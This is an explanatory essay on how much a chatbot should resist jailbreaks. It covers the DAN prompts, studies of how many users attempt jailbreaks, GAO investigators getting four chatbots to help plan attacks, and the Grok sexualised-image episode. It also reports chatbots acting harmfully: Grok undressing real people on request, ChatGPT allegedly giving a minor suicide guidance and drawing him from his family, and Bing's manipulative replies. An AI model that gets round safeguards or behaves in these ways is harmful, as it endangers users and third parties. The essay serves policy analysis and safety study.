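# Deciding how far a chatbot should resist jailbreaks when few of its users attempt them

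## What jailbreak resistance is and why the number of jailbreakers matters

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can discuss almost anything, including subjects their developers do not want them to discuss. Developers therefore build safeguards, which are measures inside or around the AI model meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful or offensive output. A jailbreak is a user's input, or series of inputs, that gets a chatbot to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one blocked behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so a user can keep using it for other requests in that class.

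Jailbreak resistance is the skill, time and money it takes to jailbreak a chatbot, together with how much a successful jailbreak unlocks. A chatbot that can be jailbroken in five minutes, but only to produce swear words, may be resistant enough for most purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has begun to grade jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards in a similar way. Its framework scores four things, according to Kumari's November 2026 article *Explained*: what new capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and how easily others can find it.

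At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Comparatively few of them try to defeat the safeguards, so developers have to decide how much effort to put into stopping those who do.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The model behind a chatbot learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and picks up dangerous and ugly material in the process. Developers then train it further. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers from better to worse. OpenAI turned the rankings into an automatic score and trained the model to produce answers that scored well (OpenAI, 2022). Refusal training applies this kind of teaching to requests the model should decline. Companies typically show the system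 thousands of such requests, and it learns from these to recognise others, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*.

Many developers add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the main model's requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. ChatGPT launched with such a filter, and OpenAI warned that it would block some harmless content and miss some harmful content. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. A developer may deliberately accept some false positives by blocking requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones. A developer can also make false positives less disruptive with a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

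Companies can also act against users' accounts. OpenAI says it warns or suspends people who keep submitting prompts that break its rules, and may ban them, according to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). This works only if the company notices the violations, and The Spokesman-Review reports that enforcement is hindered by the enormous volume of activity and by companies' wariness of shutting out legitimate customers.

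Defence in depth means layering several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. It requires the developer to run the service. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, including its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies.

### Why users can talk a refusal round

A language model receives the developer's rules and the user's request as one run of text and predicts what should follow. In ordinary software, by contrast, a rule is a line of code that nothing a user types will change. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into databases through the boxes on web pages, until programmers learned to separate commands from data so that the database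 never runs the data as a command. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one.

The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel gave much the same account to Deutschlandfunk, the German public broadcaster, explaining that the chatbot has to weigh its rules against the user's input each time. A jailbreak makes the user's input count for more. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, which makes it more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

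Refusal training also has gaps. Developers try to close them with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Developers find some of these failures themselves through red-teaming, in which people or programs test safeguards by trying to defeat them.

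The wording of some requests does not show whether their purpose is legitimate or harmful. Knowledge or a task is dual use if it serves both kinds of purpose. For example, a request to probe a computer network for weaknesses may come from a thief or from the people who defend the network. The security firm LayerX reported a loophole of this kind to Anthropic, and The Spokesman-Review found that it was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some attackers, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

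### Plain requests, jailbreaks and planted text

News stories about misbehaving chatbots often treat three different failures as one. In the simplest, a user asks for something harmful without using any trick, and the chatbot answers because a safeguard is missing or did not work. OpenAI conceded at launch that ChatGPT would sometimes do this. Some models had hardly any safeguards. When Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, put forbidden questions to an early open model named Dolly without any jailbreak, it answered them about 86% of the time. This kind of failure can affect any user, including a child who asks out of curiosity.

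A jailbreak requires intent. The user knows, or soon learns, that the chatbot will refuse, and works to get round the refusal.

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party plants text where the chatbot will read it, and the chatbot treats that text as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The recruiter has broken no rule and sees nothing odd. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. A service can suffer prompt injection even if all its users behave well, so the number of users who attempt jailbreaks has no bearing on how well a chatbot should withstand planted text.

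### A pastime that began with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a week people were getting past its refusals for fun. Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, invited readers to try to get ChatGPT to list ideas for crimes, and noted that others already called the activity "jailbreaking". The term came from iPhone owners, who used it for removing Apple's limits on which apps they could install.

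That December a 22-year-old student posted on Reddit about a persona called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", under which ChatGPT answered questions it would otherwise decline. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, and they rewrote the prompt. By February 2023 they had reached DAN 5.0, which went viral.

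Much of what people extracted was harmless. Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a website for collecting jailbreaks, told Metz that a success felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. He had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, but also to get what he thought were better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. A professor at Georgia Tech used one to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the attention as "democratized red teaming".

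Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 user accounts, 632 of which had shared a jailbreak only once. A small group of 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and shared them for others to use.

### The argument from small numbers

This history makes it natural to think that jailbreakers deserve little of a developer's attention. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made a related case early on in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. The argument from small numbers goes roughly as follows.

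1. Few users circumvent a chatbot's safeguards.
2. Those who do know what they are asking for.
3. Developers should therefore judge safeguards by how they serve everyone else, and should spend little on resisting determined users.

This argument has merit. Someone who deliberately gets a chatbot to insult him can't reasonably complain when it does. Failures in ordinary use also add up. If one in a thousand of those 700 million weekly users saw something upsetting they hadn't asked for, that would be 700,000 people every week. Stricter safeguards also usually produce more false positives, which affect people who weren't attempting a jailbreak.

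But the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It needs two further assumptions, namely that harm is spread across users more or less evenly, and that the person harmed is the person typing. A rough formula shows what the first assumption leaves out:

harm from jailbreaks = number of users × share who try × chance of success × average harm per success

The argument is based only on the second term, the share of users who try. If one in a million of the 700 million weekly users tried to jailbreak a chatbot for some serious purpose, that would still be 700 people. The total harm would be negligible if they could get only rude poems, however often they succeeded, but the last term could outweigh everything else if even one of them could get real help with a weapon. The share of users who try is therefore a poor guide to the share of harm they cause. The terms also affect each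 other, since one person who publishes a working jailbreak raises both the number who try and their chance of success.

The Spokesman-Review reports a case from Anthropic that shows how far apart the two shares can be. One team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, a tiny fraction of Claude's customers, used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

It also shows why we can't assume that the user bears the harm. The staff and clients of those organisations had asked Claude for nothing. The same is true of a person whose face appears in a fabricated intimate image, or a pensioner who receives a convincing fraudulent letter. The second premise, that jailbreakers know what they are asking for, is an appeal to consent, but a user can consent only for himself. If someone else will be harmed, the user's knowledge makes matters worse, because it means he is acting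 on purpose.

How much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker is a separate and harder question. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with two simulated plots, one to cause mass casualties with an explosive and one to damage the electrical grid. GAO published the findings that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, but that the investigators bypassed them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though its staff had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

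IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by questioning whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. This is a question about uplift, which is what a chatbot lets someone do beyond what other available tools already allow. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one. Its test is good evidence that a determined person can get past the chatbots' safeguards, but much weaker evidence about how much a real attacker would gain.

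### Three different goals

Disputes over jailbreaks often go astray because one side attacks a goal that the other does not hold.

No developer offers perfect resistance, which would mean that no input ever gets past the safeguards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that every chatbot has been cracked. Further work on resistance therefore makes sense only if partial resistance is worth having.

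A more modest aim is to raise the skill, time and money an attack takes until most people give up or their repeated attempts expose them. Chatbots do differ in how hard they are to defeat. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested widely accessible jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, and found that some systems resisted the kinds it tried while others had numerous vulnerabilities. Attacks can also be very cheap. In 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew harmful responses from six models for less than $50, The Spokesman-Review reports. Making a chatbot harder to attack has limited benefit, because an attacker who finds it too difficult can turn to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Resistance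 therefore protects most where a closed model can do something dangerous that open ones cannot yet do.

A chatbot that is good enough for ordinary users declines plainly harmful requests, does not produce unprompted abuse, and seldom refuses a harmless question. OpenAI leaned towards this standard in 2022, when it asked especially for reports of harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". The argument that jailbreaks matter little because few users attempt them is essentially an argument for going no further than this standard. That may be right for some harms, and a developer can apply only this standard to insults while making help with weapons as hard to obtain as possible.

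A developer choosing between these goals, or anyone judging that choice, has to count the users who try to get past safeguards and sort the possible harms by who suffers them. The next steps are to estimate what a successful jailbreak gives the attacker, measure how much resistance the available defences provide, and assess the burden those defences place on everyone else. The developer can then set a target for each kind of harm. Any realistic target will let some jailbreaks through, so the developer also needs a way to catch them and a plan for when someone reports a working jailbreak.

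## Counting the users who try to get past safeguards

Published estimates of how many chatbot users attempt jailbreaks range from well under 1% to about a quarter. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Someone who pasted in a DAN prompt once in 2023 would be included in a survey of whether people have ever tried a jailbreak, but not in a count based on last week's users. Someone who spends an evening trying to get around one refusal is one person but may make fifty attempts. Anyone who quotes a share therefore needs to say what counts as an attempt, whether the unit is people or conversations, and what period the count covers.

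### A million conversations with ChatGPT

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and the start of May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They then counted the addresses that had used each of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the collection.

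Those counts add up to 1,297 addresses, or about 0.6% of the total. The true number for these seven prompts may be lower, because an address that used two of them is counted twice. Many of the users were persistent. Together they submitted the prompts 9,845 times, or between seven and eight times per address. The 211 addresses that used the most heavily used prompt submitted it more than 18 times each.

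Success rates for the seven prompts ranged from 16% to 71%, with an average of about 50% when weighted by use. DAN had the most users, at 531 addresses, and the lowest success rate. But Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. By that measure, a sexually explicit paragraph would count as a success, but calm, accurate instructions for something dangerous might not.

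Most of the objectionable requests in the collection were about sex. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the two classifiers, flagged about 6% of all user messages, and it categorized 88.5% of those as sexual. The flagged messages include plain requests as well as jailbreaks, but several of the seven prompts have names that refer to erotica, so the jailbreakers were probably also looking mostly for sexual content.

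The 0.6% figure underestimates how many people attempted a jailbreak on this service. The search covered only seven known prompts, so it missed anyone who wrote their own or copied one of the many less popular prompts that Shen and colleagues collected.

The service was also unusual in being free and requiring no account, so users had no subscription to lose if they misbehaved. That probably attracted people who wanted to test its limits. But users had to agree twice to being recorded, which presumably put off people with something serious to hide. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over other public collections, it flagged 3% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also records real people talking to chatbots, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where people chose which of their conversations to post. Anthropic, which has used WildChat to test research methods, says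 in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the collection leans towards casual and creative use, unlike Anthropic's own traffic.

Counting IP addresses also gives only a rough count of people, because one user may appear under several addresses, at home and on a phone, and a whole office may share one.

### How the definition drives the figure

A year later, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found a share about eight times as large. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six collections and classed about 5% as jailbreak attempts and 1.6% as successful ones. Nearly half of the conversations came from WildChat itself and most of the rest from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the higher figure is not evidence of a new and worse-behaved group of users.

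Creo and colleagues used a different definition and a different unit, the conversation. They scored the user's side and the chatbot's side of each conversation for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.5. They recorded a failed jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic and a successful one if both sides were. They did not consider the user's intent because it is hard to measure reliably in data of this kind.

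Under this rule, a user who swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet may count as a failed jailbreaker. Someone who asks for an explicit love scene and gets it may count as a successful one, even if the chatbot had never refused anything. A polite request for help with a poison counts as normal conversation, however the chatbot responds. So the 5% includes many people who weren't attempting a jailbreak and leaves out some who were, which means it can't serve as an upper or lower limit. The pool also contains about 78,000 conversations from two events at DEF CON, a hacker convention whose community may actively look for ways past the restrictions.

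A different threshold or classifier would also have changed the result. Creo and colleagues used the classifier Detoxify for most of their data. Zhao and colleagues had used it with a much lower threshold of 0.1, and it flagged 8% of user messages in WildChat. At least one of their two classifiers flagged 10.5% of the messages, but both flagged only 3.7%.

The loose definition also weakens the main conclusion of Creo and colleagues, that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. We would expect that result if many of the supposed jailbreaks are ordinary conversations with coarse language. Their comparison over time is more informative. In WildChat, the toxicity of what users wrote stayed roughly level, while the toxicity of the replies dropped in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models. A developer that tracked only successful jailbreaks would have seen fewer of them,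 though as many people may have been trying as before.

Both studies describe the users of early chatbots, which in WildChat's case were mostly GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4. Many people who use chatbots today had not started when data collection ended.

### Asking people whether they have tried

Surveys avoid the need to guess users' intent from text. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women said they had jailbroken a chatbot. The survey's percentages imply that roughly 890 people answered the question, so the share would be about a quarter.

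This is about forty times WildChat's 0.6%, but both figures may be right. The survey covers anything a respondent considers a jailbreak, at any time and with any prompt. Some respondents may have understood the question loosely. Another 25 wrote only that the chatbot had told them it couldn't do what they asked, which describes a refusal, not an attempt to get around one. People who knew more about chatbots, or had used them for a very short or very long time, were more likely to report a jailbreak.

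The surveyed users who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot mostly gave reasons that weren't alarming. Many wanted to explore its limits or amuse themselves, and others wanted information it had refused to give. This last reason matters when designing safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses too many harmless questions gives ordinary users a motive to learn how to jailbreak it. But a survey is a poor way to find the few users with worse reasons, because someone planning a fraud is unlikely to admit it.

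### What developers publish

Developers could better count the users who attempt jailbreaks, since they hold the full record of what people type, but they mostly publish the number of times they took action.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. We can't infer from this how much the number of people attempting jailbreaks changed, because a ban can follow any breach of Anthropic's terms, including use of Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. More users, better detection or a campaign against people who open accounts in bulk could each produce such a rise. Some bans were also mistakes, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 in the first half of 2026, when users made about 398,000 appeals.

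OpenAI gives no comparable total in *Trust & transparency*, but it lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. The number of reports can exceed the number of users involved because, as OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains, the company may file several about the same user or image. The reports also don't necessarily involve a jailbreak. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period, and more than four-fifths of them concerned files that matched known abuse images. Uploading such a file is a grave offence whether or not the user gets the chatbot to produce anything.

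The figures that European law requires are no easier to use. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that the company files warnings under the heading for suspensions. A count of suspensions would therefore include people who were only warned.

Another weakness of all such counts is that they include only what the developer caught. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the ways OpenAI finds violations: classifiers, lists of blocked terms, matching against known files, and user reports. A successful jailbreak that nobody notices appears in none of these figures, so a developer with poor detection could publish a reassuringly low number.

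OpenAI's threat reports describe some of the most determined misusers, but only as case studies. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists accounts that OpenAI banned for romance scams, for posing as law firms and American officials, and for a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI counts networks rather than people, with more than 40 since 2024 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, and a network may have a few members or hundreds. Some of these users may never have needed a jailbreak, since a letter in the style of a law firm looks harmless on its own.

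The closest figures to a recent share of users who try to get past safeguards come from a pilot in which Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude. Three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR, each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Claude read the conversations, which the researchers never saw, answered the researchers' questions about each one, and sorted the answers into clusters with short descriptions. Anthropic's staff then reviewed the clusters and withheld or edited descriptions of how users had got round safeguards. The affected clusters accounted for 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

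Each percentage covers every conversation in an affected cluster, whether or not that user got round a safeguard, so the figures don't establish a jailbreak rate of 3–4%. Staff also checked the clusters for quality and privacy, and may have removed some on those grounds. The system discarded clusters that were too small, which could hide rare behaviour. Anthropic also warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes assume the worst and overstate safety problems. Still, the figures suggest that getting round safeguards was common enough in 2026 to form recognisable groups within a quarter of a million conversations.

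None of these publications states what share of users attempted a jailbreak in a given month. The companies could estimate it by having people review a random sample of accounts and judge whether each user was trying to get around a refusal. Someone assessing a developer's safeguards can reasonably ask whether the developer has done this.

### From shares to head counts

Even a very small share of users is a lot of people on a large service. If 0.1% of a billion users attempt a jailbreak, that is a million people. At WildChat's 0.6%, it would be about six million. For a company chatbot with 5,000 users, 0.6% is 30 people. Because these counts differ so much, two developers could be right to make different decisions even if they agree on the share.

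The number of people attempting jailbreaks matters partly because they help one another. A group of 30 may include nobody patient enough to invent a new jailbreak, but a group of a million almost certainly will, and everyone else can copy what those inventors publish. A developer therefore has to defend against the most skilled jailbreakers, and the percentage of users who attempt jailbreaks doesn't measure their skill.

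Neither the number of people who try to get past safeguards nor any public dataset shows how many of them are dangerous. WildChat and the survey suggest that sex, curiosity and fun account for much of the activity. When attempts are rare, even an accurate classifier may flag more harmless requests than real attempts.

### When the safeguard is missing

Every count so far depends on what the chatbot refuses. If it writes explicit fiction on request, people who want explicit fiction have no reason to jailbreak it. If it refuses, some of them will try to get past the refusal, and others will give up and never be counted as jailbreakers. The Grok episode of January 2026 gave some idea of how many such people there may be.

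Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing images on X, including other people's. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

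Two analyses estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. That implies about three million of an estimated 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The group also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes bikini pictures as well as far worse images.

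The same sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given the sample size, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance variation alone. This range doesn't account for errors in judging age.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, took no position on the exact volume but concluded that the safeguards had been insufficient. X and xAI had blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests in harmless-sounding words. Some users no doubt did this, and they were jailbreakers in the ordinary sense. But Conger and colleagues describe users who in many cases needed no jailbreak, because they simply asked Grok to remove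 someone's clothes and it did.

Nobody has published how many people made the requests. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Even if each of the three million images had come from a different person, which is very unlikely, those people would be less than 4% of that number. The episode therefore shows that a minority of users can produce millions of abusive images within days when doing so takes no skill, but not that most users will do such things once they can. Comparable tools already existed elsewhere, yet Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. That is far fewer than three million, though videos and still images aren't strictly comparable.

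On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and xAI began blocking requests there for sexualised pictures of real people. The Privacy Commissioner cites samples by AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation, in which over half of Grok's images around the turn of the year contained people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the proportion had fallen to close to 10%. The new filters can't explain the whole drop, because the paywall also changed who was making requests. X later told the Commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but gave no baseline.

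Other regulators have not yet reached a conclusion. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had made no finding against X when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in October. The European Commission's case was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

The Canadian findings also show that xAI had considered beforehand, in its privacy assessment, that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It relied on its existing safeguards and on a limit on queries from people who weren't logged in, which would push "bad actors" to use accounts that it could ban. It rated the remaining risk as low. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make sexualised deepfakes if the safeguards were too weak to stop them. Vergnolle found a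 similar gap in X's risk reports under EU law, where X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" and did not assess Grok.

xAI had planned for a few malicious people, when the number who would misuse the tool depended on how easy it made the misuse. A developer with strong safeguards could make the same mistake in reverse, by seeing few jailbreak attempts and deciding that it can afford to relax. Before doing so it should also count the users who ask plainly for the blocked material and give up when the chatbot refuses, because they are the ones who would get it if the safeguard were gone.

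## Sorting the harms by who suffers them

Counting jailbreakers gives equal weight to the person who wants an obscene limerick and the person who wants to break into a hospital's network, but they differ in who gets hurt if they succeed. People who argue that a chatbot needs little resistance to jailbreaks because few users attempt them are assuming that jailbreakers hurt only themselves.

### The case that safeguards protect ordinary users

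Narayanan and colleagues stated this view most fully in their 2023 essay. They think "model alignment" (changes to the model itself, such as refusal training) works well against unintended harm but poorly against people who set out to do harm.

Narayanan and colleagues describe earlier models to show how well training on human rankings of answers has worked against accidental harms. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could already write homework essays, but it produced offensive stereotypes when researchers simply typed the opening words of a joke about two Muslims. Meta released its Galactica model a couple of weeks before ChatGPT's launch and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. No company could sell the public a chatbot like that. Training on human rankings largely solved the problem, and Narayanan and colleagues credit it with creating a multi-billion-dollar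 industry.

Such training works well against accidental harm because ordinary users aren't looking for its gaps. If a model behaves well on the requests people usually make, an odd string of words that would make it misbehave can go unnoticed for years without hurting anyone. But an attacker searches for that string and needs to find it only once.

Narayanan and colleagues sort the people who intend harm by their resources. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with even a small budget can pay someone to strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so it makes little difference to them whether ChatGPT can also be jailbroken. Casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who generates dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people, use finished products and won't install a model and tinker with it. Imperfect defences are enough against them.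 The company that runs the product can watch for known attack text and act against accounts, and refusal training makes misuse more trouble.

Narayanan and colleagues call the hand-wringing over jailbreaks misguided. The people who worry about jailbreaks treat each one like a software vulnerability, where a single failure can cause irreversible damage. For a chatbot that only writes text, Narayanan and colleagues prefer a comparison with social media moderation, where one failure usually does little harm, though many can add up. They think it silly to blame a developer when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him.

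People who repeat this argument often overstate it. Narayanan and colleagues exclude filters that use a separate model, so they don't assess safety classifiers. Their reason for discounting determined attackers is that those attackers can turn to other models, not that there are few of them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view of ordinary users in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* by measuring what those users were likely to see. They scored GPT-4's answers to 52,002 requests that simulate everyday use, using a tool that estimates how likely a passage is to be toxic. Only 13 answers, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5. Most of these were responses to requests for something rude or to language questions, such as which word could replace "stupid".

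Zhang and colleagues also tried some jailbreak prompts. A method from an earlier paper no longer worked, but a more recent prompt made ChatGPT swear at the user over a harmless question about financial advice. They judged that normal users were unlikely to be harmed this way, because such prompts take skill to write and OpenAI can usually recognise and patch them. They based this opinion on a handful of prompts and did not measure the risk. Their reasoning also barely addresses users who copy a prompt instead of writing one, and the study, like WildChat's success rates, covered only toxic language.

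In his March 2024 post on the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection, Willison wrote that the most common risk from jailbreaks is that someone tricks a chatbot into producing something embarrassing and posts a screenshot, which brings the company bad press. The main victim is then the company, which can decide for itself how far to go to avoid embarrassment. Willison added that he hadn't heard of a real case in which a jailbreak helped a user commit a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise. He wrote this before the state-sponsored hackers used Claude against some 30 organisations.

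### Ordinary users who meet offensive output unasked

Resisting jailbreaks does not protect users who get harmful output without seeking it. People paste in jailbreak prompts such as DAN on purpose, so blocking those prompts does nothing for someone who asks for a recipe and gets abuse. The developer helps that person by finding out where the model misbehaves in response to ordinary requests.

Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 20 requests for insults in 18 languages. The German answers had an average toxicity score of 0.60, against 0.41 for the English ones. Even some harmless requests led to answers in German and Portuguese that scored around 0.5. But when the researchers translated the German insults back into English, the average fell to about 0.40, close to the English score. The scoring tool may rate German text as more toxic than equivalent English text, or the translation may have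 softened the insults. Finding out which would have helped ChatGPT's German users more than blocking another version of the DAN jailbreak.

Training can also go wrong. Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing chatbot gave manipulative and insulting replies in early 2023. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that some chatbots have done harm despite this kind of training, and that it can't fix a product whose concept is creepy. The number of jailbreakers makes no difference in any of these cases.

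### The person who gets round the refusal

The classic argument for leaving alone people who risk harming only themselves comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. On this view, adults may read about dangerous drugs, climb mountains without oxygen, and write violent pornography for themselves, and a chatbot that helps them acts like a library. A user who persists after the chatbot refuses has been warned and has chosen to go ahead.

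Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* quotes the journalist Ashlee Vance on a case that fits this argument quite well. A man called HudZah wanted to build a nuclear fusor, a small device that fuses atoms. Claude was reluctant, but he persisted until it gave him detailed guidance, including on how not to die while building it. He had evidently studied the subject, and most of the risk was his own. If Claude had kept refusing, he might have built the fusor anyway with less safety advice. But a fusor runs on high voltage and can give off radiation, and his neighbours hadn't agreed to any risk.

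Mill was writing about coercion by the state and by public opinion. A company that declines to help someone isn't coercing him, so under Mill's argument users have good reason to complain about needless refusals but no right to an answer. Mill also excluded children from his principle, and he allowed a passer-by to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. The argument therefore covers a user who is an adult, is thinking clearly, understands the danger, and puts nobody else at risk. A chatbot can seldom check any of this. Getting past a refusal doesn't show that a user is thinking clearly, because people in a crisis can also be very determined.

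### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions for suicide and drew him away from his family. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes a chat transcript in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all".

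OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. It also says that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he turned to had ignored him. Orlins, a public defender who sides with the family, reports in *Objection* that the company also argues that Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent, that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got round its protections by disguising why he was asking. If he did disguise his reasons, he was a jailbreaker in the ordinary sense.

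The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. They also say that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, since it blocks users who seek copyrighted material, but chose not to. No court has yet tested these allegations at a trial.

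Both accounts could be true. Adam may have got round a refusal, and the refusal may have been so weak that a plausible excuse was enough. Either way, a breach of the terms of service is poor evidence that he consented to the harm. He was a minor and in distress, so the argument from adult autonomy doesn't apply to him. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI also had far more evidence of his state of mind than a chatbot usually has of a user's.

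He was not a rare kind of user either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will try to get round a refusal, and a developer that discounts harm to jailbreakers because it assumes they know what they're doing also discounts harm to these users. It can still treat adults and children differently. After the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, Thubron reports, and a month later it relaxed some other restrictions on mental health.

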